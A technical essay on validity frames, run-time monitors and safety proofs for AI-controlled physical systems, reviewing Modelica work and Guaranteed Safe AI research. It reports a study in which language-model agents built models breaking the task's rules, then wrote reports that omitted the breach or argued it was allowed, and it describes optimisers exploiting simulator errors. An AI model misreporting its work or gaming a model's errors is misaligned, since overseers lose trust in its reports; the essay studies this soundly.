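*Towards a Common Standard for Uncertainty Quantification* (Bajand, Larsson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single file format for Modelica models, functional mock-up units and System Structure and Parameterization (SSP) packages. SSP is a standard for describing how several packaged models fit together. The file lists the uncertain parameters and their distributions, the results of interest and the simulations to run.

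In the simplest example, a manufacturer wants to know whether at least 95 percent of its electric motors will reach the advertised idle speed. The winding's resistance and inductance vary from motor to motor, so the software runs 1,000 simulations with different values of both. The inductance matters only while the motor starts, and the resistance accounts for most of the variation in final speed. These results apply to a motor with a 12-volt supply and no mechanical load.

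A larger example uses a hydraulic valve from the manufacturer Parker Hannifin. An electric current opens the valve, and the flow q through an opening of area A follows

q = A·√(Δp/K)

where Δp is the pressure difference and K combines the fluid's density with the shape of the opening. Manufacturing differences can change K by up to 20 percent either way. At a current of 415 milliamperes, this gives flows from 12 to 15 litres per minute.

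The file declares an operational domain (the inputs for which the model is usable) of 0 to 900 milliamperes and 0 to 20 bar in the return line. Bajand and colleagues ran their uncertainty study at only ten points, all at 1 bar and from 345 to 525 milliamperes, a fifth of the declared current range. The format stores these points as well as the domain, so a careful user can see the difference, but a program that read only the domain would accept 800 milliamperes and 15 bar.

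Bajand and colleagues state that their proposal describes uncertainty only through parameters and covers only the effect of those parameters on the results. All the simulations therefore use the same equation, and the spread of their results cannot reveal an error in it. For example, the square root in the valve equation assumes turbulent flow, but the flow of cold, thick oil may be laminar and proportional to Δp. The 1,000 simulations would give the same range of flows whether the real flow was turbulent or laminar. Bajand and colleagues plan to add comparison with measurements next.

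Extensions to FMI, the standard for functional mock-up units, must leave a unit usable in tools that don't support the extension. Older tools can therefore still run the model, but they may ignore its uncertainty data without warning the user. In Modelica, each tool would store the data in its own way and use the shared file for import and export.

A related extension, SSP Traceability, records the history of a simulation task. Heinkel, Vandamme and colleagues (2025), in *Traceability and Support of Simulation & Modeling using SSP-Traceability Layered Standard*, describe a core set of model metadata that includes the model's purpose and its validation procedure and criteria. A simulation tool can fill in the model and software versions automatically, but an engineer has to supply the objective and the quality criterion and judge whether the results met them. Heinkel and colleagues list "valid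 parameters" outside the shared core, among the entries specific to individual standards. A file with only the core entries could therefore describe the model's validation without giving a range that software can check.

### Operational domains at Saab

The aircraft manufacturer Saab combines models from different parts of the company into large simulators, whose users cannot know every model in detail. *Objectively Defined Intended Uses, a Prerequisite to Efficient MBSE* (Rosenlund, Hällqvist and colleagues, 2024) proposes storing each model's operational domain in the SSP Traceability metadata file. The file identifies the requirement that the model met in that domain and can list any tests that failed within it.

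In one example, a model's designer first declares a rectangle of altitudes from 0 to 22,000 and speeds from 0 to 2.3 times the speed of sound. After testing, the file contains a seven-cornered region that covers about 23 percent of the rectangle. This region is a *convex hull*, the shape of a rubber band stretched around a set of points. The smallest rectangle that contains it is 57 percent larger. The file doesn't give a unit for altitude, so other software would have to get the unit from the model.

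Rosenlund and colleagues found that a hull containing no failed tests also excluded many conditions in which the model had passed. Their format therefore allows several validity regions for one model, such as a small one without failures and a larger one in which 5 percent of the tests failed, and users can choose between them. A single failure near the middle of a region is still hard to interpret.

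They also tested whether engineers could predict a system's domain from those of its components, using an aircraft cooling circuit connected to the equipment it cools. They ran 300 tests on the equipment model, 800 on the cooling model and 500 on the two together. They hypothesized that the combined system is usable only where the two models' domains overlap, and concluded that this hypothesis "should not be discarded". The support is weak, as they acknowledge by asking for tests on other systems. All the tests used steady conditions, and they compared the domains in only two of nine input variables. Two domains can overlap in those two variables even if no full set of nine values lies in both.

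A model passed a test if the simulation did not crash, the solver reported no errors or warnings, each time step finished quickly enough and the results settled. The heat capacity model of the quenched steel ball could meet all four requirements and still give temperatures wrong by tens of degrees. The paper argues that sufficiently explicit requirements, such as 95 percent accuracy, would make separate validation unnecessary. But the reported tests included no accuracy requirement, so the regions show where the models run reliably, not where they match an aircraft. The same file could also store a region based on measurements, but those would have to be made first.

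### Comparing measured conditions with the frame

Rosenlund and colleagues suggest warning users during a simulation when a model leaves its tested region. A machine that uses a model to make decisions can do something similar while it operates. An assertion in a simulation tests calculated values, but a *run-time monitor* in a machine can test measured ones:

1. Sensors measure the influencing factors, such as temperature or speed.
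2. Software compares the measurements with the stored validity frame.
3. If the conditions are inside the frame, the machine continues to use the model.
4. If they are outside, the system warns an operator, switches to another model or falls back on a response that doesn't need the model.

The monitor has to react before conditions reach the limit of the model's validity. Suppose a model of the copper winding is valid up to 39.5 °C, the thermometer can be wrong by 1 degree, and switching to another model takes 5 seconds. If the winding can warm by 0.1 degrees per second, it may warm by 0.5 degrees during the switch. The monitor should therefore act when the thermometer reads 38 °C.

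A runtime validity check also needs a separate result for limits that it could not check. Gall and colleagues describe a Modelica library that reports each requirement, such as a limit on how often a pump may start, as satisfied, violated or not tested. If a temperature sensor fails, "not tested" is the correct result for a limit on that temperature, and a system designed to be cautious would treat this result like a violation.

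### Switching models while driving

Biglari and Denil used validity frames to choose between models for a self-driving car. In their simulated scenario, the car approaches two slower cars in its lane, and the nearer one is faster than the one in front of it. If the nearer car signals a lane change, the self-driving car stays in its lane. Otherwise, the self-driving car changes lanes to overtake.

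The car has to predict where other cars will be. The simplest model assumes that they move at constant velocity, and a more detailed one assumes constant acceleration. Both assume that the other cars stay in their lanes, so neither is valid when an indicator is blinking. A third model simulates lane changes and is valid whether or not an indicator is blinking, but it needs much more computation.

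At design time, Biglari and Denil arrange five such models in a graph of their relationships. They then convert the graph by hand into a decision tree, which the car can search quickly while driving. The tree first separates situations by influencing factors such as the indicator. Within a branch, the car may use the simpler model if both models lead to the same decision. Running both to check this would take longer than running only the detailed one, so the method also relies on a map prepared in advance that shows where the simpler model is close enough.

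The 2023 report does not measure how much time switching saves. In an earlier study, *Towards Real-time Adaptive Approximation*, Biglari, Mertens and Denil (2022) ran 400 simulations with each of two prediction models and found that the constant-acceleration model needed 22.74 percent more computing time than the simpler one. This figure covers only the prediction step and excludes the time needed for monitoring and switching.

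The more detailed constant-acceleration model is sometimes less accurate than the constant-velocity model. If a car keeps accelerating at 0.8 metres per second squared, the constant-velocity model is wrong by 3.6 metres after three seconds and the constant-acceleration model is exact. But if the car stops accelerating just after the prediction starts, the constant-acceleration model is wrong by 3.6 metres instead. In the 2022 simulation, the constant-acceleration model generally had smaller errors than the constant-velocity model, but its errors were largest when acceleration changed. An error of 3.6 metres may not matter for a distant car, but it could change whether a nearby gap is judged large enough.

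Biglari and Denil assume engineers have already validated all the models. The switching rule compares the models with each other, so it cannot detect an error they share. If the road is icy and every model assumes normal grip, the models may all lead to the same wrong decision.

Selecting a model is also difficult near the boundary between two frames. Biglari, Gomes and Denil (2025), in *Towards a Validity Frame of Multi-Modal Surrogate Models for Traffic Simulation*, trained two neural networks to predict waiting times in a district of Antwerp, one for light traffic and one for heavy traffic. Each predicted well in conditions like those in its training data. Neither worked when cars entered the roads at twice the rate used to train the heavy-traffic network. The training data came from a traffic simulator, so the frames describe agreement with that simulator, not with real traffic.

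The frames in the traffic study are meant to overlap only slightly, so that it is clear which network to use. Some overlap can be useful in operation, however, because if one model's range ends exactly where the next begins, the system switches back and forth when traffic density fluctuates around that value. With overlapping ranges, the system can switch to the heavy-traffic model at one density and return to the other model only at a lower density.

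### A suspension with three springs

A component chosen with a model can have a validity frame too. In *Validity Frames for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Biglari, Denil and Gomes (2026) illustrate this with a car suspension that can change the stiffness of its springs. They simulated one wheel, with its share of the car's mass, crossing a bump at 13 speeds from 10 to 70 metres per second. Their smoothing score, where higher is better, combines the car's displacement, the number of oscillations and the time they take to die away. Soft springs generally scored best at low speeds and stiff springs at high speeds.

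The paper defines three controllers, each with an assume-guarantee contract that promises a minimum score within a speed range. However, the paper's table and formula give different ranges for the same controllers:

| Spring stiffness | Promised score | Speeds in the paper's table (m/s) | Lowest simulated score there | Speeds in the paper's formula (m/s) | Lowest simulated score there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
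| 12 kN/m | At least 0.65 ± 0.05 | 0 to below 25 | 0.65 | 0 to 30 | 0.58 |
| 22 kN/m | At least 0.60 ± 0.05 | 25 to 40 | 0.60 | Above 30 to 50 | 0.61 |
| 35 kN/m | At least 0.65 ± 0.05 | Above 40 to 70 | 0.65 | Above 50 to 70 | 0.72 |

If the ±0.05 is a margin, the 12 kN/m spring must score at least 0.60. It does at every simulated speed in the table's range, but at 30 metres per second, which only the formula allows, it scores 0.58. A monitor that used the formula would report no violation there. The running text differs again. It limits this spring to speeds below 25 metres per second but places the violation above 45. It also gives 45 metres per second, or 162 kilometres per hour, as the usual upper limit for a calm driver on city streets. The speeds are clearly illustrative, but the contradiction shows why software should generate the contract and the monitor from the same stored data.

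A spring can still achieve the promised score of 0.60 outside its frame. The 12 kN/m spring falls below 0.60 only at the simulated speeds from 30 to 45 metres per second, and at 70 it scores 0.68. A frame with a single speed interval cannot represent both ranges where the spring scores well enough while excluding the gap between them. The 22 kN/m spring scores at least 0.60 at every simulated speed, and switching between the three springs never improves on it by more than 0.06. Biglari and colleagues acknowledge that one fixed spring could cover the whole range. They use the example to illustrate a compromise between high performance in a narrow range and acceptable performance in a wide one.

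Another option is to search for a new spring setting whenever the car leaves its validity frame, using simulations at its recent speeds. This can find a better setting than the three fixed choices, but the car has to keep using the old one until the search finishes. It can switch immediately if the controllers are prepared in advance.

All the scores come from simulation. Biglari and colleagues say that engineers would validate the model on a test bench with a real suspension, but they did not do this themselves. The contracts therefore describe how well the springs perform in the model, and a real car could score lower even within the right speed range.

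### What a monitor can miss

A monitor can check only what its sensors measure. The suspension contracts include speed but not the car's load, although extra weight makes a car bounce more slowly on the same spring. A fully loaded car at 20 metres per second therefore passes the check, even if nobody has simulated that case. In the lane-changing example, a driver who moves over without signalling takes the prediction outside its frame, and a monitor that reads the indicator cannot detect this in advance.

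A monitor can measure how closely current conditions resemble earlier ones, instead of setting a limit for each variable. The suspension paper suggests using an *autoencoder* for this, though it does not build one. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. After training on conditions from validation experiments, it usually reconstructs similar conditions well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large reconstruction error would trigger a warning.

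An autoencoder's reconstruction error measures how unfamiliar the operating conditions are, not how large the model's error is. If the autoencoder were trained on data from the platinum thermometer's whole range of 0 to 100 °C, its reconstruction error at 50 °C would be low, even though the straight-line model's error there exceeds the tolerance. Conversely, 70 metres per second is far outside the speeds used to select the 12 kN/m spring, but the spring still reaches the promised score at that speed. An autoencoder could therefore miss a real violation or warn about a harmless departure from its training data.

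*Quantifying Local Model Validity using Active Learning* (2024) proposes training a second model to estimate the first model's error under particular conditions. The software then compares this estimate with the tolerance. Training the second model requires correct answers to compare with the first model's output. These can take a lot of work to obtain, so the method chooses the new data points that should be most informative. For the thermometer, a few reference measurements near 50 °C would reveal the error that an autoencoder misses. The estimate can still be wrong where nobody has collected data, so it makes sense to monitor unfamiliarity as well.

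A running machine can also compare the model's predictions with what happens. Biglari and colleagues suggest using the validity frame to interpret any differences. If a prediction fails inside the frame, the machine may be faulty, but outside the frame the error may come from the model. This assumes that the frame includes every important factor. If it omits load, for example, a heavily loaded car could look like one with a broken spring.

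### When there is no valid model left

Detecting a violation helps only if the system still has a safe response. Above 70 metres per second, all three suspension controllers are outside their valid ranges. The car could keep its stiffest spring and signal the driver to slow down to a speed that the simulations covered. An aircraft in a storm or a chemical reactor that is overheating may not be able to return to its valid range so easily.

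The response also takes time. A self-driving car that travels at 20 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 4 seconds and 40 metres to stop. If the monitor detects the problem when an obstacle is 30 metres away, braking alone cannot prevent a collision. The monitor therefore has to predict, while the car still has room to stop, whether conditions will leave the frame, and that prediction may need its own model.

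A fallback has a validity frame too. If a wet road limits the car's braking to 2.5 metres per second squared, the car needs 80 metres to stop. A monitor that allows only 40 metres would then start the fallback too late, even if it detected the original violation correctly.

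## What a safety proof shows when the world model is built from components

If no fallback is certain to work in time, engineers need evidence before they deploy a machine that it cannot reach a dangerous state. Some researchers want this evidence to come from mathematical proof, even for machines that an AI system controls. Such a proof applies to a model of the machine and its surroundings, and engineers could build much of that model from the component models they use in other simulations, such as resistors, pipes and heat capacities.

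### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches with three parts:

- The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, for example that a fluid never gets hotter than 450 K.
- The *verifier* produces a proof that the AI system meets the specification in the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

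The safety proof depends heavily on the world model, because the AI system can be a neural network that nobody understands. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification. Where feasible, it should also *overapproximate* these effects, which means allowing for more behaviours than can occur. They also want it to represent the domain in which each of its pieces applies. A world model made of component models would therefore need a validity frame for every component.

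*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each kind would give. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator, and level 3 is a causal model that experts have fully audited. Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a *sound abstraction* of physical laws, meaning that everything the real system can do has a counterpart in the model. An ideal resistor fixed at 100 ohms fails this test as a model of a copper winding whose resistance reaches 105 ohms at 39.5 °C. A component that allowed any resistance from 95 to 105 ohms would pass for temperature effects if the winding stayed between 14.5 and 39.5 °C.

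### From the model to the real machine

Suppose an AI system controls a heater for a fluid, and the fluid component is valid between 250 and 400 K. The safety specification says that the fluid must never exceed 450 K, because a seal would fail. Let F be the validity frame and ε the largest difference between the simulated and real temperatures inside it, say 5 K. A proof about the model then covers the real heater if three premises hold:

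- *Accuracy:* while the real fluid is inside F, its temperature stays within ε of a model run.
- *Containment:* every model run stays inside F, more than ε away from its edges.
- *Margin:* every model run meets the specification with at least ε to spare.

The margin premise limits the simulated temperature to 445 K, but containment limits it to just under 395 K. The heater therefore cannot operate between 400 and 450 K, although the seal would survive those temperatures. To operate in that range, the engineer needs a component model that is valid at higher temperatures.

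Containment needs a proof even though the engineer chose the component for this range. Measurements support the model only while the real fluid is below 400 K, and the only evidence that the fluid stays below 400 K comes from the model, so without a proof the argument is circular. A proof of containment removes the circularity. Suppose the real fluid starts inside F and at some moment reaches 400 K for the first time. The model has been accurate to within 5 K up to that moment, so the simulated temperature is at least 395 K. The verifier has shown that no model run gets that hot, so the real fluid cannot have reached 400 K.

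No verifier can prove the accuracy premise. Like any contract's guarantee about reality, it needs measurements. The bound ε also has to hold for the whole run with the controller connected. An on-off controller, like the thermal cutout, can take opposite actions in the model and the real system when their temperatures differ slightly, and the difference can then grow.

Tests over a single time step can be a poor guide to ε. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, studied neural networks that predict the motion of a four-legged robot. Networks trained to predict only one step ahead did better in one-step tests than networks trained on their own longer predictions, but after 100 steps (two seconds) the one-step networks' errors were 2.6 times as large.

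The error bound can also vary with the conditions. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) estimates it from data as a function of the machine's state and the controller's input. The paper uses this bound to design controllers for simple models of a small wheeled robot and a pendulum, with high confidence that each controller also meets its specification in a detailed simulator. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) describes an earlier method that gives a guarantee for every state, including those without data. Both methods measure only the gap between a simple model and a more detailed one, not the gap to a physical robot.

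### Assertions as assumptions or obligations

Someone has to translate the component models into a form that the verifier can use, and a mistake in the translation can make a proof worthless. Suppose the fluid component contains the assertion T < 400 K, and a faulty controller never switches the heater off. The simulated fluid then warms from 300 K at 20 K per minute, passing 400 K after 5 minutes and 450 K after 7.5 minutes.

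If the verifier treats the assertion as an *assumption*, it considers only runs in which T stays below 400 K. It then has to prove this statement:

if T is always below 400 K, then T never exceeds 450 K

This is true of any heater and any controller. For the faulty controller, no ten-minute run satisfies the assumption, so the verifier discards all of them and the proof succeeds with nothing left to check. If the verifier instead treats the assertion as an *obligation*, it has to prove that T stays below 400 K in every run. It fails and reports the crossing at 5 minutes. A translation that leaves the assertion out gives another result again:

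| Treatment of T < 400 K | Runs that cross 400 K | Result for the faulty controller |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Discarded | Proof succeeds |
| Obligation | Reported | Proof fails, with a crossing at 5 minutes |
| Left out | Followed with equations outside their range | Proof fails at 7.5 minutes, if the equations are still roughly right |

Leaving the assertion out is risky because the equations may be wrong above 400 K. If they made the simulated temperature level off at 440 K, the proof would succeed no matter how hot the real fluid became.

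It is easy to treat a model's assertions as assumptions by mistake. A Modelica simulator stops when an error-level assertion fails, so if the assertion limits temperature to 400 K, the results file ends there and every temperature in it meets the specification. Defining the model's behaviours as the trajectories that satisfy all its equations and assertions has the same effect. The same can happen with the min and max attributes of a variable. A translator that keeps only error-level assertions would also drop any limit that the library author wrote as a warning.

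A common check is to have the verifier try to prove something impossible, such as 0 = 1. If it succeeds, the assumptions have excluded every run. But the check doesn't detect assumptions that exclude only some runs. If the controller overheats the fluid only when a sensor fails, the assumptions exclude those dangerous runs but keep the ordinary ones, so the proof of 0 = 1 correctly fails.

Some conditions have to remain assumptions. If the weather determines the air temperature around the heater, a verifier cannot prove that it stays below 30 °C, so a monitor has to check this in operation. A sensible rule is to treat a condition as an obligation whenever the AI system can influence it. In a small closed room this would include the air temperature, because the heater warms the room. Dalrymple and colleagues apply the same principle to proofs based on the laws of physics by also requiring,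 in the specification, that the system never leave the domains where the theories are known to be accurate.

### Why optimisers find a model's errors

An AI system that searches for the best action can leave a component's validity range more often than a human operator would. Suppose it has to send as much current as possible through the 100-ohm copper winding without heating it above 150 °C. The surrounding air is at 27 °C and removes 0.024 watts for each degree the winding is warmer than the air. If the world model ignores the effect of temperature on resistance, the system will choose 0.172 ampere, which heats the real winding to about 269 °C. The actual limit is 0.141 ampere.

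At a cautious 0.05 ampere, the same model is wrong by less than half a degree. Its error grows with the current and makes high currents look safer than they are, so a search for the highest permitted current leads to one where the error is large.

Searching through many options has a similar effect even when errors are rare. Suppose the model greatly overrates one in every 10,000 possible controllers. A test of 100 randomly chosen controllers has a 1 percent chance of including one of these. A search through a million would include about 100 and tend to select them because their predicted scores are too high.

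For decades, researchers have documented automated searches that exploit flaws in simulators. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects cases from evolutionary search in physics simulators. When Karl Sims evolved virtual swimming creatures, some moved by rapidly twitching small body parts, which made the simulator's numerical errors accumulate. In another experiment, creatures with only a few cells could exploit the rule that set the simulator's time step, so the creatures evolved to have few cells. The automated search that designed a filter around an overloaded resistor is a milder example from engineering.

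Better predictions don't necessarily produce working controllers. Singh trained walking controllers inside the neural networks and tested them in a conventional physics simulator. A published network produced controllers that walked, but every network that Singh trained from scratch produced controllers that fell or stood still. Singh also made 18 copies of the published network and trained them further on data from the test simulator. All 18 then predicted better than the original at one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced controllers that failed. The recording that came with the published network contains no falls, so a network trained on it has no examples of falling to learn from. Some of these failures may reflect generally poor models rather than controllers exploiting a particular error. None of the tests used a physical robot.

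*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) treats the problem mathematically. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and its value J is the total reward expected from following it, with later rewards counting for less. A world model is *exploitable* if there are two policies π and π′ for which

J_real(π) > J_real(π′) but J_model(π′) > J_model(π)

so the policy that is better in the model is worse in reality. The paper proves that such a pair exists in any set containing all policies that may change over time. The only exceptions are models that rank every policy exactly as reality does and cases where all policies have the same value. It extends the result to other large sets of policies.

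The proof shows that a bad pair exists, but not that an optimiser will choose it or that the difference is large. The paper therefore also derives a planning horizon within which reversals larger than a chosen size cannot occur. *Dream-MPC* (2026) offers some practical support for short horizons. It reports only small differences between predicted and actual results when a controller swung up a simulated two-link pendulum, and suggests that the short horizon and replanning at every step were probably responsible.

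What a safety proof shows depends on how the engineer obtained ε. A true worst-case bound covers every run inside F, including the ones an optimiser prefers, but an average error or the largest error in a random sample does not. A neural network's estimate of its own uncertainty may be no better. Singh found that the estimate ranked predictions well by reliability, but only 4.6 percent of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with the 68 percent expected of a well-calibrated estimate.

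Another optimiser can be used to search for the worst case. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) sets up a game in which one player adjusts the simulator and the other looks for the policy whose simulated and real values differ most. This can find errors that random tests miss, but failing to find a large error doesn't prove that none exists.

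### World models that AI agents write

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write much of a world model as readable programs. Recent studies of Modelica give some idea of how well this works and whether the resulting models come with their assumptions stated.

Frochte and Schmidt (2026), in *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, gave sixteen language-model agents descriptions and measurements of five devices, four simulated and one a real switching magnet. Each agent had to build a Modelica model from library components and list the model's physical assumptions in a report. The agents running Opus 5 and gpt-5.6-sol succeeded in every run on the simulated devices.

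The reports were less reliable than the best models. Six models of a battery-powered drive matched the measurements but represented the battery in ways that violated the task's rules. None of the six reports mentioned a breach, and several included an argument that the construction was allowed.

One of these six models also created energy. The library's motor component has a single constant that links speed to voltage and current to torque. The agent replaced the component with separate blocks and fitted two constants, 0.614 and 1.158. In a 20-second experiment, the simulated motor took in 31.4 kilojoules of electrical energy and delivered 59.2 kilojoules of mechanical energy. The model's errors were still barely larger than the sensor noise, and it passed five experiments that the agent had never seen. The report mentioned the two constants but claimed that the data required them.

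The wrong values for the battery and the motor windings compensated exactly for the error, so more measurements of the same kind could not have exposed it. Frochte and Schmidt found it by comparing the power entering and leaving the motor. If an engineer put this motor model into a larger world model with an accurate model of an 80 percent efficient generator, 100 kilojoules drawn from the battery would return about 151 kilojoules to it, ignoring other losses. A verifier could then correctly prove that the simulated battery never runs flat.

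The study also gives a reason to build world models from library components. A well-designed component can enforce a physical law even if it has no stated validity range. Of the 68 models that contained such a motor, 64 used the library's version, in which the energy balance holds automatically.

Models that agree with all the measurements can diverge outside the measured range. In one task, the motor's inductance affected the current for about half a millisecond after each change, but the data had only one sample every 50 milliseconds. The agents' estimates of the inductance varied widely with little effect on the fit. When Frochte and Schmidt tripled the input, the errors of the accepted models ranged from about the noise level to more than six times that level.

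Agents did better when told what the client would accept. In three agent-task combinations with many poor fits, all nine runs failed under the original instructions. After Frochte and Schmidt added a numerical limit on the error, 13 of 24 runs succeeded, and in nearly all runs the agent compared its results with the limit. A client could state the required validity range in the same way.

An agent also has to keep track of such requirements while it revises a model. Wang (2026) warns in *Beyond Executable Models* that agents can lose track of assumptions or rely on simulation results from an earlier version of the model. Wang's software lists the requirements, each with the quantity to observe, the scenario to simulate and the condition to meet, and the agent has to collect new evidence when the model changes. On 232 Modelica tasks, agents using this software passed 202 with either of two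 language models, while the same language models passed 185 and 187 in Claude Code, a general coding tool. The comparison tests the software as a whole, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the list.

Other work focuses on whether the code runs and has the right structure. *ModiGen* (2025) tests language models on 126 Modelica components and classes, graded by the Modelica features they need, such as connections and inheritance. *Simulation Code Generation for Fluid Systems using Large Language Models* (2026) found that the models it tested had difficulty producing executable Modelica code, and it advises users to always validate the result by hand.

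### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds tools for such proofs through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple originally directed. ARIA's *Programme Discussion Report* (2024) describes Modelica and other existing modelling formats as "not adequate" for the programme because they cannot express probabilistic models of real systems, keep track of those models' versions, or express proofs about neural controllers.

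This criticism is about what the language can express, and the report does not discuss whether Modelica's components match real hardware. A more expressive language would make it easier to write a resistor whose resistance can lie anywhere in a range, which would help with overapproximation. But translating an existing component into that language would not restore the effects its author left out.

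In November 2025, ARIA stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the programme because it expected general models to gain most of the necessary abilities anyway (*AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). It also extended the programme's toolkit beyond the control of physical systems to areas such as software and hardware verification. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. The announcement gives the speed of AI progress as the reason for the change and does not mention the accuracy of world models.

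The programme's new thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), covers assumptions in more detail. Ammann expects AI to take over much of the search for proofs, so that trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme therefore wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions, and monitors that check observations against the world model. It also wants models that can represent uncertainty whether or not the probabilities are known.

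These tools could help an auditor notice that a pipe model assumes slow changes in flow, but someone would still have to measure the resulting error. For scientific models, such as climate or epidemic models, Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. This is a weaker goal, because the two cold-water pipe models would meet it even in a hot system.

### The dispute over model accuracy

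Sceptics think a safety proof is weakest in its assumption that the world model matches reality. The speaker in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues does not solve the safety problem: "you've just moved it around a bit". Developers still have to show that the world model is accurate enough, and the speaker would rather they spent the time analysing specific threats.

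*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* describes how engineers used a verification tool to rule out internal faults in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. The proof did not cover the physical landing. According to the essay, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20 percent of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would still leave about 40 percent of missions failing. The essay also argues that a proof about the real world needs detailed data on its starting state, which is rarely available for anything as complex as a human body.

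A comment on the essay says that some of its examples are much more ambitious than the actual proposals. For example, predicting the effect of any DNA sequence on a person is far beyond current models, but Dalrymple and colleagues proposed proving that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain listed pathogens. Another reply accepts most of the essay's specific points but argues that AI systems will soon be much better at mathematics. That would make proofs easier to produce without making the world model more accurate.

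Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is only partly true of component libraries, because omitted effects, such as a resistor's lead inductance, stay hidden. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) argues that AI world models likewise often leave out their operating assumptions and uncertainty bounds.

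Another argument is that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because the AI system needs accurate predictions only along the path it chooses, while a safety proof needs them along every path the system could take.

Another of their replies is that the guarantee can include the chance of an error in the world model. If that chance is at most p at each time step, a proof over n steps holds in reality with probability at least

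(1 − p)ⁿ

With one step per second and p at one in a million, this gives about 92 percent for a day and 7 percent for a month. A guarantee over a long period therefore needs an extremely small p. The bound on p also has to hold in the states the AI system steers toward, where an optimiser may have made errors more likely.

*Overapproximation* avoids the need for an exact model. Suppose a corrected controller switches the heater off at 380 K, but the heater takes up to half a minute to respond. If the fluid warms at exactly 20 K per minute, it peaks at no more than 390 K. If the engineer is unsure of the rate and allows anything from 15 to 25 K per minute, the highest possible peak is 392.5 K, still below the 395 K limit. Allowing up to 40 K per minute would raise that peak to 400 K, and the verifier would reject a heater that is probably safe.

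A wide enough range can cover effects that nobody thought of. If a world model allows the two coils to have any total inductance from 16 to 24 millihenries, it covers their magnetic coupling even without a term for it. But a range can only cover an effect that the varied parameter is able to produce. A resistor model that allows any resistance from 40 to 60 ohms cannot represent lead inductance at high frequency, because resistance never shifts the timing of the voltage relative to the current.

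Sets of models help when the data fit more than one model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes methods that accept a new policy only if it is an improvement in every plausible world model. For the battery-powered drive, the measurements were consistent with two kinds of friction, so a verifier could check a controller against both. Checking against several models does not protect against an effect that all of them omit.

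*Run-time monitoring* allows a proof to depend on conditions that the verifier cannot guarantee. In the self-driving example of Dalrymple and colleagues, monitors check the world model's assumptions and switch to a backup system before the assumptions fail. Ghosh (2026), in *Reduced-Order Models*, proposes a related test for models that control power, cooling or chemical plants: for every action, the model must either predict the result within a certified tolerance or signal that it cannot. By this test, a model with a small but reliable validity range is more suitable than one that is usually more accurate but gives no warning when it is wrong. But reliable warnings can be hard to obtain. Singh tested two measures for detecting bad predictions without knowing the true outcome, and neither worked as an alarm during a run.

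The strongest reply is probably that the accuracy premise is easier to satisfy in narrow domains. Engineers design computers to follow exact rules, so a world model of a program can be much closer to reality than a model of a pipe. Ammann cites an earlier US programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by security experts, including on a manned helicopter.

Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into even some formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. In some memory chips, a program that accesses one row of cells rapidly enough can change the data in a neighbouring row. The program's world model treats the two rows as independent, much as the schematic treats the two coils.
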